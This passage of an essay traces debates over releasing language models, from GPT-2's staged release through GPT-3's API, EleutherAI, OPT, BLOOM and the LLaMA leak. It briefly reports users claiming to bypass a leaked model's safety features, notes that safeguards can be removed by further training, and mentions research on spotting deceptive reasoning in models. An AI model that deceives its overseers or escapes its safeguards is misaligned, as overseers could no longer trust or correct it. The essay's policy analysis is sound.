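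Eric Zelikman, a student at Stanford, accepted much of this in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient. He expected a copy to appear within months, and he agreed that governments and large companies could build their own. He still wanted OpenAI to withhold the model, because releasing it would let anyone fake public support for a cause with any number of short, differently worded comments. He also argued that delay would give lawmakers a chance to respond. For legitimate research, he suggested giving the model to non-profit institutions under contracts specifying what they would study.

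Zelikman also asked how people would adapt if anyone could produce such comments. Websites could require every user to prove their identity, but that would end anonymity. People could listen only to those they already trusted, but then open forums would stop working. Longer posts might be harder to fake for a while, but few people want to write at length every time they comment. Howard had argued that people need to use a tool to understand its limits. Zelikman answered that people could understand the tool well and still have no good way to protect themselves.

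Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) made a more specific case for release in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, arguing that defenders need the generator to detect its text. They built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles from a headline, and found that people trusted its articles more than disinformation written by humans. A detector based on Grover told the model's articles from real news with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detector they tested. They concluded that developers should release strong generators publicly.

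OpenAI's own detector weakens that conclusion. It was based on RoBERTa, a model that analyses text rather than writing it. The larger of the two versions OpenAI used had 355 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as GPT-2, but it still recognised about 95% of GPT-2's text. This result shows that a defender can build a fairly good detector without using the generator as its base. It doesn't show which experiment's detector was better, because the two experiments used different generators and different texts. The detector still has to learn from the generator's output, but a developer can supply samples without supplying the weights, as OpenAI had done in May. Samples are less useful for studying what happens after fine-tuning, because researchers need the weights to fine-tune a model themselves.

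Grover's developers were also more cautious in practice than their conclusion suggests. They published the code but at first gave the larger weights only to researchers who asked by email, then released them to everyone several months later. In *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers (2019) suggested that reviewers might in future study a smaller model and vote on whether to publish the full one.

A vote would also have answered the complaint that OpenAI had made its decision alone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, doubted that any single laboratory could judge its own work objectively. It objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists but not to academics, and had published a list of dangers without serious analysis. The EFF wanted OpenAI to at least give academic researchers the full model. The partnerships and staged release that OpenAI announced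 in May partly addressed these complaints, but OpenAI still chose the partners and decided when to move to the next stage.

### When publication helps attackers more

Both sides borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI had called its approach "responsible disclosure", a term for telling a software company about a flaw and giving it time to fix it before publishing. The EFF replied that no company could fix society's vulnerability to fake news, and that OpenAI had set no date for publication. Gokaslan used the same comparison to argue that several months was too long, because security researchers often wait only about a month.

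*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argued that AI researchers were relying too heavily on this comparison. It proposed weighing how much a publication would help attackers against how much it would help defenders.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or learning it from each other, and whether they could use it. It therefore helps most those who are skilled enough to apply a result but could not have found it themselves, a group that Shevlane and Dafoe place in the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into this zone depends on what the researchers publish. A new scientific idea mainly helps highly capable groups, while code helps less skilled ones. Weights help people who cannot pay for training, which in GPT-2's case meant anyone without about $50,000 or a sponsor to cover it.

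This answers part of Howard's argument about governments. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote that even if the most capable attackers can build a model, researchers should consider the less capable ones who cannot. They also rejected the excuse that a publication does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Every group could say that, so each should ask what decision it would want the whole field to make.

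The same two considerations apply to defenders, and Shevlane and Dafoe added three more. Publication helps defence if it leads more people to look for a solution, if an effective solution exists, and if that solution is cheap enough to use.

Software flaws do well on these measures. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own, so secrecy protects less. Physical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace all the locks. The design of a uranium-enrichment centrifuge helps someone make a bomb but does not help anyone build a better shelter.

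Shevlane and Dafoe thought misuse of AI would often resemble the lock problem, because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice because it usually works, and no update can replace the habit. A detector might help, but it could require monitoring private calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When the Grover team removed the articles that its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect until the team retrained the detector on many new examples.

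They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that could be misused would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. The framework does not settle whether to publish, because it deliberately leaves out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories. It also doesn't put numbers on its factors, so two people could apply it to GPT-2 and disagree just because they had different estimates of how many attackers lacked $50,000.

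### A test or a rehearsal?

A real test of staged release requires a reasonable chance that the release will be stopped. OpenAI said its partners' findings could change the plan, but it never said which findings would. It released the full model even after the Middlebury team showed that extremists could adapt it. By then Gokaslan and Cohen's copy had been public for more than two months, so withholding the full model would have given little protection.

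Some people involved valued the staged release mainly for its effect on later models. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said that developers of much more powerful AI would need historical examples to learn from, and that OpenAI was creating one. Cohen thought withholding the model had slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

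Clark later moved to Anthropic and returned to the decision in a 2024 essay. He wrote that people can be right about a future danger but wrong about its timing, which becomes a problem when they use the forecast to justify policy in the present (quoted in Willison 2024, a software developer's blog). Training costs had also fallen so far by May 2024 that, according to Willison, anyone could train a model like the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20.

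The episode did show that partners could study a model before its release. No full-sized copy had leaked by August, although four institutions were working with the model. Restricted access does not always prevent leaks. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a service before releasing the weights, and Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later.

OpenAI also learned how far other laboratories would cooperate without being required to. Hugging Face, which builds language software, decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and AI21 Labs published only a version of its text generator no bigger than the models already available. But not everyone held back, which was the problem Joliot-Curie had worried about in 1939, and two students who disagreed with the delay ended it.

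## GPT-3 and the argument that the know-how was already public (2020–2021)

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, so reproducing it would take far more than a few weeks of donated computing. OpenAI described the model in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. It let approved customers use the model as a service, rather than publishing it in stages as it had with GPT-2. EleutherAI's volunteers soon set out to build an open version, arguing that the paper had already disclosed nearly everything that mattered.

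### A published method and a private model

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* was useful to a rival. One table lists eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. For each, it gives the number of layers, the amount of text processed between adjustments of the weights, and the learning rate, which controls how large those adjustments are. Finding good values for these settings, called hyperparameters, by trial and error takes a lot of computing time.

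In June OpenAI opened an application programming interface (API) that let customers' software send text to GPT-3 on OpenAI's computers and receive a continuation. It began as a free two-month private test, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering a service: the income would help pay for its research, it would reach more companies because most could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily than with a published model.

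OpenAI reviewed each product before launch, asking who would use it and how open-ended it was. It considered a product riskier if users could generate large amounts of text on any subject, and safer if the product limited the topic or length or had a person check the output. OpenAI promised to cut off customers who used the model for spam, harassment, radicalisation or fake grassroots campaigns.

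Tens of thousands of academic researchers also applied for access, but OpenAI started with a very small number and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. That September, OpenAI (2020) also agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products, which gave a commercial partner the broadest access outside OpenAI.

### The case for structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) developed OpenAI's arrangement into a general proposal. He pointed out that a model's weights are information that people can copy and pass on, but are also a tool when run on a suitable computer. A developer that offers a model as a service can let people use the tool without giving them the information they would need to copy or alter it.

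Shevlane thought that publishing only part of the information was a poor safeguard, because it either keeps people from using the technology at all or lets them use it for anything. Microsoft researchers, for example, built a chatbot called DialoGPT that often produced offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text, but users could find substitutes online. He had a similar objection to GPT-2's staged release, since a smaller model may write less convincing fake news but is also worse at everything else.

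Structured access requires use controls, which determine who may use the model and for what, and other controls that prevent users from escaping those limits by altering the model or making their own version. For example, capping the number of requests makes it harder to train a copy on the model's outputs (distillation). A service can also enforce narrow uses. A company that wants a chatbot to answer only mathematics questions can put a few sample exchanges before each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declines to discuss politics. That text passes through OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could notice if the company later removed the restriction.

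Shevlane also suggested ways services could offer researchers more. A researcher could send the developer a program for examining the model's inner workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. Approved researchers might get deeper access if they agreed not to share details that would help someone rebuild the model. Nobody knew how much a developer could reveal this way without giving the design away.

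An obvious objection to structured access is that it gives developers too much power. Shevlane answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that a shared platform could host models from many developers. He also doubted that publishing a model distributes power, because publication lets each person use the model freely but gives nobody a say in how others use it. He compared this to making handcuffs widely available, which would not give more people the power to make arrests. His answer is weaker for 2020, when OpenAI set the rules for its own product.

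### What EleutherAI built

EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a chat server that anyone could join. Phang, Bradley and colleagues write in *EleutherAI* (2022) that most of its early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. In 2021 the group released GPT-Neo, in versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, followed in February 2022. Each was the largest public English model of its type when it came out. The group also published its training text, the Pile, which is about 800 gigabytes, and software for testing models.

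In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) compared their model with the largest version of GPT-3 available through OpenAI's service. On LAMBADA, the word-prediction test that Leahy had used for his GPT-2 copy, GPT-NeoX-20B got 72% right and GPT-3 got 75%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, they got 26% and 41%. GPT-NeoX-20B was better at subtracting two-digit numbers but much worse at adding three-digit ones.

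The amount of computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens it processes. GPT-NeoX-20B processed about 470 billion tokens and GPT-3 processed 300 billion, so GPT-NeoX-20B needed a little under a fifth as much computing. That was still more than volunteers could pay for, so CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, provided the hardware. The final run used 96 specialised chips for about 1,830 hours.

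### Does safety research need the weights?

EleutherAI published *Why Release a Large Language Model* in 2021, when its own largest model had at most 6 billion parameters. It argued that some important safety research is possible only with a large model's weights. It cited the needs of interpretability research and pointed out that some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, become noticeable only in large models. It also took seriously the possibility that the first AI able to transform society would be a larger model with the same basic design as GPT-3, in which case research on models like GPT-3 could still apply to it.

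There is good evidence that public models helped research. Black and colleagues listed seven papers on the limits and ethics of language models that earlier releases had made possible, including work on how much training text models memorise and on finding and editing the facts stored in them. Another group found that GPT-J did better on sums that appeared more often in the Pile. Black and colleagues could not check whether GPT-3 had the same weakness because OpenAI had not published its training text. They also couldn't afford to run all their tests on GPT-3. They ran the tests with no examples in the prompt, but skipped most of those with five because longer prompts cost more.

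Shevlane's proposal could meet some of these needs. A developer could run an outside researcher's program on a private model, and cheaper access would have let Black and colleagues finish their tests. But interpretability researchers often change their approach after seeing each result, which is slow if every attempt has to go through the developer. They would also need a company's permission to study its product. These are good reasons for some researchers to have the weights, though many of the published papers were based on experiments with models much smaller than GPT-3.

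EleutherAI considered such research safe because GPT-3 had caused no catastrophe. That record is weaker evidence about spam or propaganda. OpenAI was checking who used GPT-3 and for what, so a lack of serious misuse would not show what people would do with their own copies.

### How much the paper gave away

EleutherAI claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release was done when the paper was published. The paper had shown that the model had a simple design and that developers could get better results mainly by spending more money on the same approach. In its essay, EleutherAI wrote that "the only secret was that it was possible." Smyth had made much the same point about the atomic bomb when he called Hiroshima the great disclosure.

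The most detailed test of this claim is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), by Ben Cottier for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He examined GPT-3 and eight similar models over about 500 hours and consulted about 30 experts. For most estimates, he gave a range that he was 90% confident contained the true figure. Many of these ranges span a factor of ten, and he warned that he was often generalising from a few cases and relying on intuition.

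Cottier's findings about the strongest developers supported EleutherAI's view. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, but they had not known how useful such a model would be or how predictably it would improve with size. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling, another developer would have taken six months to make either discovery, with a range of one to 18 months.

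The technical details in the paper helped too, but less. EleutherAI could not afford to search for the best hyperparameters, so it based them on OpenAI's. It chose a learning rate between those of the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, and about the same batch size as the larger one. Cottier estimated that this shortened the project by a month (range: zero to three months), though elsewhere he put the saving at two weeks. In general, he thought that publishing all the hyperparameters saves 8% of the computing cost of copying a model (range: 1% to 20%).

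OpenAI did not publish its training code, which slowed others down. Rethink Priorities estimates that having such code would have sped up EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B by two months (range: one to six months) and OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3, by two weeks (range: one to six weeks). Meta's team had more resources and experience. EleutherAI lost about another four weeks (range: one to ten weeks) because it had to make its own dataset. These estimates suggest that the know-how was only partly public, and that the missing parts delayed the less experienced team more.

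The 99% figure is not based on a calculation, but it is plausible for a developer like DeepMind, which needed only the idea. Cottier found that the main obstacle for most others was computing power, followed by engineering skill, neither of which the paper provided.

Even if the figure is right, it supports holding back the next paper more than it supports publishing the next model. Cottier estimated that OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by four months and that DeepMind delayed the paper on its rival model by nine, partly to keep powerful models from spreading. He thought both delays had probably worked.

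### The six-month lead

EleutherAI wrote that OpenAI had estimated its lead over replications at about six months at best. This figure probably comes from an October 2020 workshop with researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021) summarized the workshop in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*. They reported a suggestion that developers might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. If this was EleutherAI's source, the group attributed some participants' guess to OpenAI and treated the low end of the range as the upper limit.

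The guess was about right for DeepMind, the strongest rival. DeepMind finished Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. But it did not publish its own paper until a year later, and it kept the weights private, so nothing had changed for people outside the leading companies.

Meta was the first group to set out to copy GPT-3 and report success. It announced OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper, and researchers could apply to download the weights. Cottier counted it as a match because its average score on 14 tests was only about 2% lower than GPT-3's. He later added that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse overall, and that he would probably no longer call it a successful replication. On that view, 23 months is too short an estimate of how long it took to replicate GPT-3.

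EleutherAI had named six other large models as proof that many developers were catching up. Cottier looked at one of them, PanGu-α, built by the Chinese company Huawei and its partners, and was 90% confident that it was clearly weaker than GPT-3. Models with similar numbers of parameters could differ in ability because developers trained them for different lengths of time.

The cost of matching GPT-3 fell considerably during those two years. Cottier's estimates, with their 90% ranges, were as follows.

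| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trials | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Better public software also made the engineering easier. Withholding the weights therefore could not keep such a model scarce for good, as EleutherAI said. But it kept the weights from most people for about two years, four times as long as the essay had suggested.

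Workshop participants widely agreed that the leading developers should use their short lead to set responsible norms for those who followed. Tamkin and colleagues thought the narrow window made this urgent, whereas EleutherAI concluded from it that there was little point in withholding the model.

### Who the most dangerous actors are

EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm. It also argued that nobody could stop well-funded actors from building their own models, and concluded that trying to keep the technology from bad actors was futile. This conclusion follows only if the most dangerous actors are also the well-funded ones. The essay did not argue that they are, but Black and colleagues later did, writing that companies and governments able to train large models were far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with one.

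They may well be right about a random individual. But releasing a model gives it to everyone, including the few individuals and small groups who most want to do harm. How dangerous someone is depends on their motive and their means, and money affects only their means. A government that wants to manipulate an election probably has both. A gang of fraudsters may have a stronger motive than most large companies but no way to train a model.

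Cottier's figures suggest who falls into this gap. He estimated that a propagandist would spend about $160,000 on computing and $250,000 on wages to run a model the size of GPT-3 for a year and produce as much text as 1% of all tweets. Building a copy of GPT-3 cost Meta about $6 million in computing alone. A group with half a million dollars could therefore run such a campaign if it had the weights, but could not make the model. He thought that hundreds to thousands of people had the skill and resources to run a model of that size independently.

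The group might also manage without the weights. It could try to get past OpenAI's checks, although 150 million words cost about $4,000 through the service, compared with $240 using a downloaded model on rented computers. It could also pay people to write. The added danger depends on how much worse these alternatives are, and in 2021 nobody had good figures. Tamkin and colleagues reported that workshop participants disagreed about whether machines or people would produce disinformation more cheaply.

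EleutherAI also reasoned that if volunteers with donated computing could build such a model, just about anyone could. The volunteers never built one equal to GPT-3. Cottier was 85% confident that, in the two years after the paper, the only publicly known models of that class came from machine-learning companies with more than $10 million, sometimes working with universities or governments. The two physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had similarly produced a credible bomb design but no bomb. Cottier acknowledged that an intelligence agency could have trained a model in secret. Withholding GPT-3's weights would not have prevented that, but it did keep the weights from people who were neither rich nor sponsored.

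### Security through obscurity

EleutherAI called the withholding of models "security through obscurity", a term for protecting a system by hiding how it works. Computer-security experts distrust this approach because attackers may discover the secret, and because hiding a flaw can become an excuse for not fixing it. The group saw language models as one more tool for attacking public debate. It argued that cheap troll farms and the algorithms that spread disinformation on social media were already doing more harm. Meanwhile, companies could put a model behind a paid service at little cost and claim to have made the world safer, it said. It compared language models to Photoshop, since nobody had banned that program or stopped people from studying faked pictures.

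The complaint about neglected threats is fair, and one workshop participant made the same comparison with Photoshop. But OpenAI had published the method and withheld a tool, so its protection did not depend on keeping the workings of GPT-3 secret. The principle also works best when publicity leads to a repair. Shevlane and Dafoe had already argued that many social weaknesses have no easy fix, so defenders may gain less from a release than attackers do. EleutherAI was right that delay would not solve the underlying problem, but a delay can still be useful if people use it to work on countermeasures, which was also why EleutherAI wanted researchers to have models early.

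### Models at the frontier and behind it

EleutherAI limited its argument by saying it would not release a model of unprecedented size, but this limit was vague. Its example was a model with a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-3, which gives no guidance on where between the two sizes a developer should stop.

The limit is also hard to reconcile with the claim that publishing the paper does nearly all the damage. If that were true of every model, withholding a huge one after publishing its method would achieve little. EleutherAI could answer that a model of unknown ability might be dangerous in itself, whoever holds it. But then releasing the finished model can add to the danger, and the case for releasing a copy of GPT-3 depends on GPT-3's good record. The argument therefore gives little support to a developer with a new, stronger model whose abilities people have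 not yet seen.

Black and colleagues made this argument more explicitly when they released GPT-NeoX-20B. They accepted that a release could speed up work on more powerful AI, but expected the effect to be small because the companies working hardest to build such systems already had better models, and the most important finding, that larger models work, was already public. They expected small laboratories and independent researchers to gain the most. They wrote that their case "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances" and urged other developers to think carefully about what to release, how and when.

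Black and colleagues also hoped alignment researchers would use GPT-NeoX-20B to try out methods that might carry over to more capable systems, though they did not think the model itself needed aligning. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Researchers could look inside the model for signs of deceptive reasoning, in the hope of learning to catch such reasoning in later systems before it did harm. They could test whether its knowledge of human writing helped it judge which actions people would approve of. They could also have it write out its reasoning, though this might not match how it really reached an answer, or have it play a character with a goal and study how that character behaved.

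GPT-NeoX-20B was only the 13th-largest model of its type, well behind the best models at Google and OpenAI. It was still the most advanced language model that people could download and use without supervision, and it could run on two high-end consumer graphics cards. Comparing it with the best private models therefore shows how little its release helped leading companies, but not how much it helped people who had no access to those models.

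EleutherAI weighed its releases individually. When Leahy and others later founded Conjecture, an AI safety company, they said publicly that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything. But the group could not be as careful with its conversations, which took place in public. Phang and colleagues acknowledged that open discussion could spread harmful information and that they had to rely on the community's norms to prevent it. That reliance is a weak point for a group that considered knowledge more dangerous than models. Conjecture, by contrast, kept its research private unless it had a reason to publish.

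## Models given to researchers on request, and the LLaMA leak (2022–2024)

EleutherAI let anyone download its models, while OpenAI offered GPT-3 mainly as a service. In 2022 Meta took a middle course, giving the weights of OPT-175B, a model built to match GPT-3, to researchers who applied for them.

### OPT-175B: weights on application

Researchers in academia, government, civil society and industrial laboratories could apply for access to OPT-175B, according to Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022). The licence ruled out commercial use. Anyone could download the smaller versions, which went up to 66 billion parameters.

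*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) gave two reasons for sharing the largest model. Outsiders could study its risks, and they could do so without using the energy needed to repeat the training. The team did not think the model was ready for products. It produced toxic text more often than GPT-3, and the team had added no safeguards because it mainly wanted to replicate GPT-3.

Meta published its training code and a day-by-day logbook, but let only approved researchers have the full-sized model. Training used 992 specialised chips, and over two months hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. When the prediction error shot up, the team went back to an earlier saved copy and lowered the learning rate. It also tried a simpler way of adjusting the weights, found that progress stalled, and switched back. Papers usually leave out failed attempts, so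 the logbook gave other teams some of the practical skill they lacked. EleutherAI had argued that publishing the knowledge did nearly all the damage, but Meta's policy fits the opposite view.

By late July 2022 more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for access. Meta (2022) had admitted 668 organisations and other applicants in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories. It gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, used an institutional email address and described their research in detail. Someone checked every form by hand before Meta sent a download link. These checks could establish that an applicant was a real researcher, but not how carefully the applicant would guard the files. The criteria also gave lower priority to newcomers, such as an undergraduate in Connor Leahy's position when he copied GPT-2.

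### BLOOM: conditions instead of vetting

BigScience, an international research collaboration, did no vetting. More than 1,200 people registered to take part, and hundreds of them helped build BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that a French public grant gave the project the use of 384 chips on a government-funded supercomputer for about three and a half months. The training text covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Like Meta, BigScience published a record of what went wrong during training.

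Anyone could download the weights, so researchers needed no publications or university address to get a copy. The model card from July 2022, which *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces, lists a Responsible AI License, which sets conditions on what people may do with a model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that such conditions are hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. A licence can restrain a company with assets and a reputation to lose, but it does little to stop an anonymous fraudster running the model on a private machine.

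### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The terms, given in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), were much the same as for OPT-175B. The licence was non-commercial, and Meta decided on each application for access separately.

LLaMA was far easier to run, though. Earlier research on getting the best model from a fixed training budget had recommended about 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) cared more about the cost of running the finished model, so they trained small models for much longer. They found that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests and ran on a single chip, whereas Meta had used 16 chips to run OPT-175B. This approach shifts costs from the people who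 run a model to the developer who trains it, which makes the weights worth more to anyone who gets them without paying for the training.

On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking applications, someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on the anonymous message board 4chan, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported. A torrent lets people download a file from each other's computers, so there is no central copy to delete. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's private AI model had leaked to the public. That suggests OPT-175B had remained with approved users only for ten months, perhaps partly because few other people had the hardware to run it.

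Meta told Vice that some people had tried to get round the approval process, but it stood by its release strategy. It also sent takedown requests, and one copy on the software-sharing site GitHub went offline, but the model kept spreading. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, found customised versions all over 4chan that June, and some users claimed to have bypassed safety features meant to block xenophobic content.

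### Why one copy is enough

Sending weights to many people is risky even if nearly all of them are trustworthy. Suppose a developer sends a model to 668 recipients, the number Meta had approved for OPT-175B by July 2022, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it. The chance that nobody leaks it is 0.999 to the power of 668, or about 51%. If each recipient's chance of leaking it is one in 200, that figure falls below 4%. Better vetting lowers the risk from each recipient, but every new recipient adds to the total. After one leak, anyone who can find the copy can get the model, and only the honest recipients are still bound by the licence.

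One bad user can do less damage with a controlled service. If three of 668 customers misuse it, the developer can close their accounts without affecting the other 665. The three may do harm before the developer notices, or return under other names, but they cannot distribute the model to others.

### Alpaca

Ten days after the leak, Stanford University researchers published a model called Alpaca. According to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*, they had Meta's permission to use LLaMA, so Alpaca shows what people could do with the weights under the authorised release.

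LLaMA continued whatever text it received, but the Stanford team wanted a model that followed instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started with 175 examples of instructions and answers written by people. They used these examples to prompt text-davinci-003, a model OpenAI offered as a service, to produce 52,000 more for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on the new examples, which took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100.

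The five students on the team compared answers from Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written them. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test was small, and the judges had developed Alpaca themselves. They also noticed that Alpaca seemed to make up facts more often than text-davinci-003.

The $600 did not include the cost of making LLaMA. Touvron and colleagues trained the largest version on 2,048 chips for about 21 days, or roughly a million chip-hours. The smallest version had about a tenth as many parameters and less training text, so it would have needed about 76,000 chip-hours. At $1.80 an hour, the price Kapoor and colleagues used to estimate the cost of a later Meta model, its final training run would have cost nearly $140,000. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's developers, told The Stanford Daily that much of Alpaca's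 performance came from LLaMA (*How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023).

Alpaca also exposed a weakness in controlled services. Most of its ability came from Meta's weights, but the Stanford team had used OpenAI's service to generate its training examples. OpenAI's terms prohibited using its model to develop competing ones, which was partly why the team limited Alpaca to academic research. Anyone willing to break those terms, however, could have bought similar examples for the same few hundred dollars.

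Taori and colleagues reasoned that, once they had published such a simple recipe, releasing the data, code and weights would add very little risk. This is EleutherAI's argument on a smaller scale, and it is more convincing here only because the expensive part, LLaMA's weights, had already leaked.

The team soon closed its public demonstration, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. By then others were making their own versions. One, Alpaca-LoRA, could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a credit card.

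### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. In the U.S. Senate letter (2023), they called it predictable and wrote that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had chosen them, and whether it had considered offering access through a service instead. They accepted that open models help research and competition, but thought developers could control centralised models better, at least for now.

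The senators could point to little serious harm from LLaMA. Their example of actual use was people generating profiles and automating conversations on the dating app Tinder. They also reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone posing as a son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it. That difference came from how Meta had trained and released LLaMA, so the approved copies would have written the same note. Stronger safeguards might not have helped much after the leak, because users can remove them with further training.

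Zuckerberg declined to comment publicly but told a company meeting that Meta was still committed to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. On 18 July, within five months of the leak, Meta released Llama 2 with its weights widely available, so its best language models were no longer reserved for researchers.

Some experts thought the senators were worrying about the wrong thing. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together had rebuilt LLaMA's training dataset, told VentureBeat that spammers would not use language models because they had much cheaper methods. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, called LLaMA's release an acceptable risk. He pointed out that an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates government had just published a better model, so withholding LLaMA would have made little difference.

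If Manning was right about the new model, the leak gave the public a model of this quality about three months early. Perfect secrecy would therefore have gained little, unless LLaMA's release had encouraged the institute to publish.

### GPT-4 and the end of published methods

In March 2023, the month of the leak, OpenAI published its GPT-4 technical report without the details of model size and training it had given for GPT-3, so a team trying to copy GPT-4 had no table of settings like the one that had helped EleutherAI.

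Touvron and colleagues complained that most existing models relied on data that was either private or described only in phrases such as "Books – 2TB". They published much more about LLaMA, including the proportions of its training text, the number of layers and the learning rates. Outsiders could use this information, as Together did when it made a copy of the dataset.

The senators nevertheless praised OpenAI for documenting its models more extensively than Meta. They were referring to OpenAI's account of GPT-4's risks and safety testing. OpenAI had disclosed a good deal about how GPT-4 behaved but almost nothing about how to build it, while Meta had mostly disclosed how to build LLaMA.

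The argument for release depends on the know-how being public. By 2023 that was still largely true of models like LLaMA, but no longer of the strongest ones. When a developer withholds its methods, releasing the weights gives rivals and criminals more that they could not otherwise get. Secrecy also leaves outside researchers with less to work with, which strengthens their case for some kind of access to the model. Rivals may still work out the methods, as DeepMind could have done once it knew that a model like GPT-3 was possible.

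Many open-weight developers later became secretive too, though a few published detailed methods again in 2025 and 2026.

### The marginal-risk test

Prakash and Manning were both asking what LLaMA added to the tools people already had. Kapoor and colleagues turned this question into a six-step test. One of their examples was using open-weight models to search for software vulnerabilities automatically, which they assessed in February 2024 as follows.

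1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or governments.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open-weight models. Attackers already had automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. They also need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
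3. Establish the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders to report flaws, and build systems in layers so that one flaw is not enough to get in.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models increase the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with one. They doubted that a controlled service would be much safer, because its developer could not easily tell an attacker's search from a defender's.
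5. Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk. Defenders could use language models too, and researchers had already used one to help a popular fuzzer test more code.
6. State the assumptions. The assessment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

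Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Open-weight image generators let people without editing skills make such images of a chosen person, had already harmed victims, and ran on ordinary laptops and phones.

The abilities of Claude Mythos Preview have since made the verdict on vulnerabilities outdated. Anthropic gave that model to defenders first in 2026, in effect trying to keep the assumption true that defenders would have the better tools.

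The test has limits, which its developers acknowledged. It does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Its result also depends on the date, because a leaked model becomes one of the existing tools against which later releases are compared. After LLaMA leaked, another model of similar ability would seem to add little risk, even though the leak had not made anyone safer.

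### The case for restriction, and the US government's answer

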